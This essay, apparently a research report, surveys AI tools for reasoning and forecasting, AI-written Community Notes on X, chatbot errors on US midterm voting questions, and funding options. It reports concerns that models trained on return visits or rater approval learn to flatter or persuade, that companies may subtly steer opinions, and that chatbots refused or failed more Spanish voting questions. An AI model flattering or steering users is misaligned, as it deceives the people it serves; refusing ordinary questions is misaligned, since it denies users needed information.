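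The other three tools are a tutor that plans a course around what the user already knows, a coach that asks probing questions, and a recommender system that picks posts the user will still be glad to have read weeks later. The tutor could first be used in organisations that run educational programmes, and the coach could support patients between therapy sessions. The recommender would be harder to establish. People who are unhappy with their social media habits might pay for it, but platforms funded by advertising lose money when users spend less time on them, so they may block software that filters their feeds. A new platform would avoid that obstacle but would have to win users from existing ones.

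Ordinary chatbots already do part of this work. The researchers concede that specialised tools may be no better than chatbots, in which case they would try to influence the companies that make the chatbots. A funder would then have little to build. They also worry that the people who would gain most from a tool for reflection, including leaders of governments and AI companies whose beliefs are already fixed, may be the least likely to use it. Those people can already afford any of these products, so lowering the price won't make them more likely to use one.

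### Forecasting and scenario planning

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes three tools for understanding events. A forecasting tool would turn a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones. It would then look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent information, and give probabilities. A scenario planner would explore what might follow from a decision by simulating the situation hundreds of times, with models playing the main actors and a "game master" model judging the results of their choices. It would then report which moments made the most difference. The third tool would analyse public records and news to suggest why a company or politician did something.

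The researchers expect the main buyers to be governments, companies and other organisations, because these tools may take a lot of time to use well and a lot of computing power to run. They give no price, but as an illustration, 300 simulations of 50,000 tokens each would use 15 million tokens, which cost between $120 and $600 on Fable 5.2. That is a small expense for a ministry but more than most people would pay to satisfy their curiosity.

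A tool can be hard to sell to an organisation even when the organisation would benefit from it. A forecasting tool, for example, may be good for a ministry as a whole, but an official has to spend money and risk their reputation to bring it in, and takes the blame if it embarrasses the minister. Forethought's researchers advise sellers to work out who inside the organisation might champion the tool and what that person would need.

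The researchers also warn that some of these tools may have to be quite good before demand is strong. A company that builds one early could go years with few sales. They suggest using that time to build components and a track record.

Investors often fund products long before customers will pay for them, so late demand doesn't always mean a gap. They are more willing to do this when they can see progress. They can see it in forecasting, because questions resolve and anyone can score the answers. In February 2026, Forethought already rated the best systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. Progress is much harder to see in scenario planning. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a model can write a coherent story that has nothing to do with how events unfold. Researchers can test the method on past events, but the results are slower and noisier. Scenario planning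 therefore looks like the better candidate for a funder, although a funder would also find it harder to know whether the money had done any good.

### Tools with the wrong incentives

By April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden had become less worried about whether people will build forecasting tools. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a Forethought article on what happens when AI does much of the development work, they say investors are probably willing to fund them and a good track record will help win users. Other useful tools still go unbuilt, but Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect building to get faster and easier for anyone with enough computing power. Their two biggest worries are about tools that work well and mislead people.

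The main worry about tools that track misinformation is trust lock-in, which automation could make more likely. A good tracker now needs editorial judgment and expertise, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once AI can supply most of the judgment and expertise, a political party with a large computing budget could build a polished fact-checker as easily as a careful newsroom could.

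The problem with building AI tools for conceptual research, such as work on which digital minds matter morally, is the lack of ground truth. Human judges are unreliable, and they become relatively more expensive as the rest of the work gets cheaper. Developers can use another AI as the judge, but the new system may then pick up and amplify the judge's mistakes. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden fear that people might adopt such tools before anyone knows how to evaluate them.

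Commercial pressure can produce misleading tools without any bad intent. An AI company may want users to keep coming back, but a user who asks whether a business plan is sound may leave for a rival if the answer is an honest "no" rather than praise. If the company trains its model on return visits, it will therefore train the model to flatter. Forethought's researchers raise this concern, and add that AI companies may later have reasons to steer users' opinions subtly, as advertisers do.

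In *AI impacts on epistemics* (Forethought, 12 April 2026), Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar find it easy to imagine a company using something like its own profits as a training signal without noticing that this biases what the model tells people. They also note that ordinary advertising easily shades into propaganda. They give no example of an AI company doing either, so their points are reasons to watch for these problems, not evidence that they have happened.

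Finnveden and Forethought's most useful observation for judging demand is that early AI systems will shape what users expect, and so what they will pay for. If people get used to assistants that agree with them, fewer will pay for one that doesn't. A company that surveyed users at that point would find little demand for accuracy, and could reasonably conclude that it was giving customers what they wanted.

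Paying for more tools does little about these problems, and paying to speed up the development of a bad one makes them worse. A funder therefore has to consider who builds a tool and how that builder earns money. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden would like builders to have both large budgets and incentives that match the public interest, but admit such organisations may be hard to find. As a compromise, they suggest that smaller organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of richer companies' tools, which could cost less than building rival tools. Like the senator's track record, these evaluations would be hard to sell, because each is worth only a little to many people. The evaluated companies could easily pay for them, but readers would then have less reason to trust the results.

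## What companies and funders have built

### Forecasting

Companies have gone furthest in forecasting. The longest record of their systems' performance comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI bots and compares them with ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It picked the ten best bots using the questions that only bots answered, then compared their combined forecast with that of the professionals.

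The score depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that then happened and the bots gave it 50%, the bots would score about -18 on that question (100 × ln(50/60)). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons:

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
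| Q3 2024 | -11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | -8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | -17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | -20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | No |

The bots improved a lot between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The Pros could still be a little better despite the last two scores, since the 95% confidence interval for spring runs from -4.87 to 2.37. Single bots are weaker than the team. The best one scored -4.51 in spring, when nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. By summer, only four Pros did. A customer who buys forecasts from one company gets one bot, so the team score somewhat overstates the quality of the forecasts on sale.

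A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives similar results. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the performance of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and that of systems built by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

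*Not So Fast* is a rebuttal from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The company's staff say AI hasn't equalled their forecasters in client work, though they call the sample small. They also quote Metaculus as reporting that its Pros lead "by a large margin", which fits the 2025 results but neither of the 2026 ones. Their better point is that tournament questions are short-term. The spring questions all resolved by May. Finnveden most wants conditional forecasts, often for years ahead, and a good score on questions like Tesla's deliveries is only modest evidence of how well AI would make those.

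Several companies already sell or trade on AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a system from one of them, FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5-10%. They could all be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040, but somebody who would have hired the human can now get a similar answer from FutureSearch for $8.

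The founders Alexander met talked mostly about trading. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but the claims call for some caution because founders who lost money have less reason to mention it at a conference. The claims fit Todd's expectation that finance would be an early use, as well as the worry that traders will keep the best forecasts to themselves.

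There is little sign of a shortage of people building forecasting bots. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists, competing for a share of $50,000. Large AI companies are also taking part, though Finnveden was unsure in 2024 whether they would. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. He works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the result, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best humans.

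The results also bear on Finnveden's doubts about scaffolding. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give a model news reports and one fairly simple prompt. One came first in early 2025 and another came second the next quarter. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, although they ran on strong models of the time. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel, called models repeatedly and combined the answers. For now, scaffolding seems to help more than it did in 2025. But Metaculus does not credit any one part of the winning system, and the next generation of models could still make most of the scaffolding unnecessary.

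The companies that built these forecasters rely on tests built by others. ForecastBench belongs to a nonprofit, and vendors use its results in their marketing, as Lightning Rod does in its blog post *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*. Without a public benchmark, each company could test its system on questions it chose itself, and buyers would have little reason to believe the score. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, prizes across all its bot tournaments total $175,000 a year, which is very little for something that so many teams use to measure their progress. This supports Finnveden's view that benchmarks are a good use of a funder's money. It doesn't show that the forecasting companies would have failed without them, because a trading firm can measure its accuracy by its profits.

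### Fact-checking on social media

X began letting AI systems write Community Notes in September 2025, about three months before Forethought's researchers proposed AI-written notes for the whole internet. Volunteers still rate the notes to decide which ones appear.

The largest AI writer of Community Notes belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work at SpaceXAI, report that this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed over four weeks in June 2026. It submitted notes on about 37,600 posts from its four main feeds, but raters approved a note on only about 3,500 of them, or 9%.

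Speed is one of the AI writer's main advantages. When it and somebody else both proposed a note on the same post, the AI's came first 60% of the time. It is fast compared with volunteers but still slow compared with how quickly a post can go viral, because it can only work on posts that X puts in its feeds after users have questioned them. The typical post in the largest feed was about three hours old when it appeared there, though a tenth appeared within nine minutes of being posted.

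The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Some of the AI's notes probably replaced human ones. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI proposals. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, in which case some of those posts would eventually have got a human note. The large rise in total notes suggests that most of them would not have, though other things on X may have changed during the year.

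SpaceXAI's staff were evaluating their own product, so an outside test is useful. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a separate AI writer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. The advantage was smaller among raters at either political extreme, especially on the right, and nearly vanished on posts about AI-generated content.

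Yet X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, against 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI's notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, and the scoring system marks down notes with few ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher than the human ones. An outside team can therefore build a better fact-checker and still reach fewer readers, because the platform controls when it can write notes and how they are scored.

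Both studies measure whether people found a note helpful, but people can find a false note helpful. SpaceXAI also trains one of its models on what raters liked before, which resembles the training that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden fear will produce persuasiveness. Requiring agreement between people who normally disagree guards against partisan notes, but does much less against a mistake that both sides share. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That is reassuring, but the study came out in 2024, before any AI writer had joined.

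Computing costs are a small part of the problem. The largest feed holds about 24,000 posts a day, so at Forethought's estimate of 1 to 10 cents per post, checking them all would cost $240 to $2,400 a day. SpaceXAI's writer probably costs several times more, because it drafts up to six candidate notes per post and runs them through several filters. A large company could still afford that, but it can't easily buy volunteers' attention. More than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for X to show a note. Funding another AI writer would mostly add to the notes waiting for ratings.

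Companies have also cut some fact-checking. Miller and colleagues note that Meta ended its third-party programme in the United States, in which professionals from outside organisations checked posts, and introduced its own version of Community Notes. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, so platforms are expanding the kind of checking that volunteers and AI do.

These two changes may work against each other. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that volunteer notes on common topics of misinformation tend to build on professional fact-checks. AI-written notes also need reliable sources. If platforms stop paying fact-checkers to phone hospitals or read court files, the notes could get worse even as the models that write them get better. Here a funder might do more good by paying for original reporting than for software.

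### Chatbots and election questions

Many people now check facts by asking a chatbot. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good paid the consultancy Dewey Digital to test seven chatbots on common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. 5.9% of answers had an error that could have made somebody miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

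Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one in ten. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

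Answering these questions, unlike forecasting, is a matter of finding the current official page and checking it. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that the rules differ across fifty states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election, so a chatbot can easily pick up the wrong state or year. Anthropic makes some of the strongest models in the world, so Claude's result is a reason not to assume that better models will fix this kind of error without anyone working on it.

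Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. If the nonprofit is right, the objection doesn't explain much of the error rate.

Microsoft said that it has since improved Copilot's answers on elections. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden hope that outside evaluations will work this way, with a nonprofit paying for one test and the company then correcting its product. But Microsoft's statement doesn't establish that the answers improved, and the company may have been planning the changes anyway. Asking Copilot the same October questions again would show whether the answers had improved, but not whether the first test prompted the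 changes.

The companies had a commercial reason to get these answers right, since a wrong polling date is embarrassing. But an outside group could still find errors by typing in popular Google searches. Across all the election questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. These errors suggest a gap in the market for checking, at least for questions that matter for a few weeks every two years. They are weaker evidence about the market for accuracy in general.

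### Research assistants and the fellowship

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer assistants that search the web for several minutes and write a report with citations. These do much of what Finnveden wanted from a tool that gathers evidence, and companies built them for paying customers. They are good enough to use in other products. GreeneiBot2, for example, used research tools from Perplexity and the news service AskNews, as well as OpenAI's search. Metaculus also had eleven of its own bots use the same model with different search setups, and chance could explain the differences in their scores. A funder probably has little to add to general web research.

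Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising scientific papers, is harder to classify. It is now a company with paying customers, but it grew out of a nonprofit called Ought, which did some of the early work before the business existed. People who expect markets to build such tools and people who favour grants can therefore both cite it as an example. Ought may have brought the product forward by years, or something like it may have been inevitable once good language models arrived.

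The clearest philanthropic effort is the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning, which supported people building tools of the kind Forethought describes. A reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter says that several of the projects are continuing, some with the foundation's support, and that the foundation was uncertain about running more fellowships. The reply names no projects and gives no amounts. Another reader asked whether anyone was working on scenario planning, and the reply pointed to a site called DeepFuture. Prototypes therefore exist, but the foundation's continued support for some of them doesn't show that anyone else wants them.

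Suppose no company sells a tool that finds contradictions in its user's political views. People might not use it even if it were free. Or they might want it, but today's models may raise so many false alarms that users soon switch it off. Or it might work well and people might like it, but too few will pay. Only the last case is a market failure, and a subsidy for the finished product would make sense only in that case. A funder can find out which explanation is right fairly cheaply by giving a prototype to a few hundred people and checking how often it is right, how many still use it after two months, and how many of those would pay.

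Success is just as hard to interpret. If a fellowship project finds customers and investors, that suggests an investor might have funded it without the grant. A project that never earns anything more clearly needed the grant, but it may have produced a useless tool.

Following the applicants whom the foundation almost accepted would be the closest available way to estimate what the 2025 fellows would have built without the fellowship. If many of those applicants built similar tools within a few months anyway, the fellowship sped up the work only a little, but it probably made a much larger difference if most of them took ordinary software jobs. The comparison would be rough, since the foundation presumably chose the applicants it thought most likely to succeed, and a few dozen people is a small sample. A funder would still learn more from it than from a list of surviving projects.
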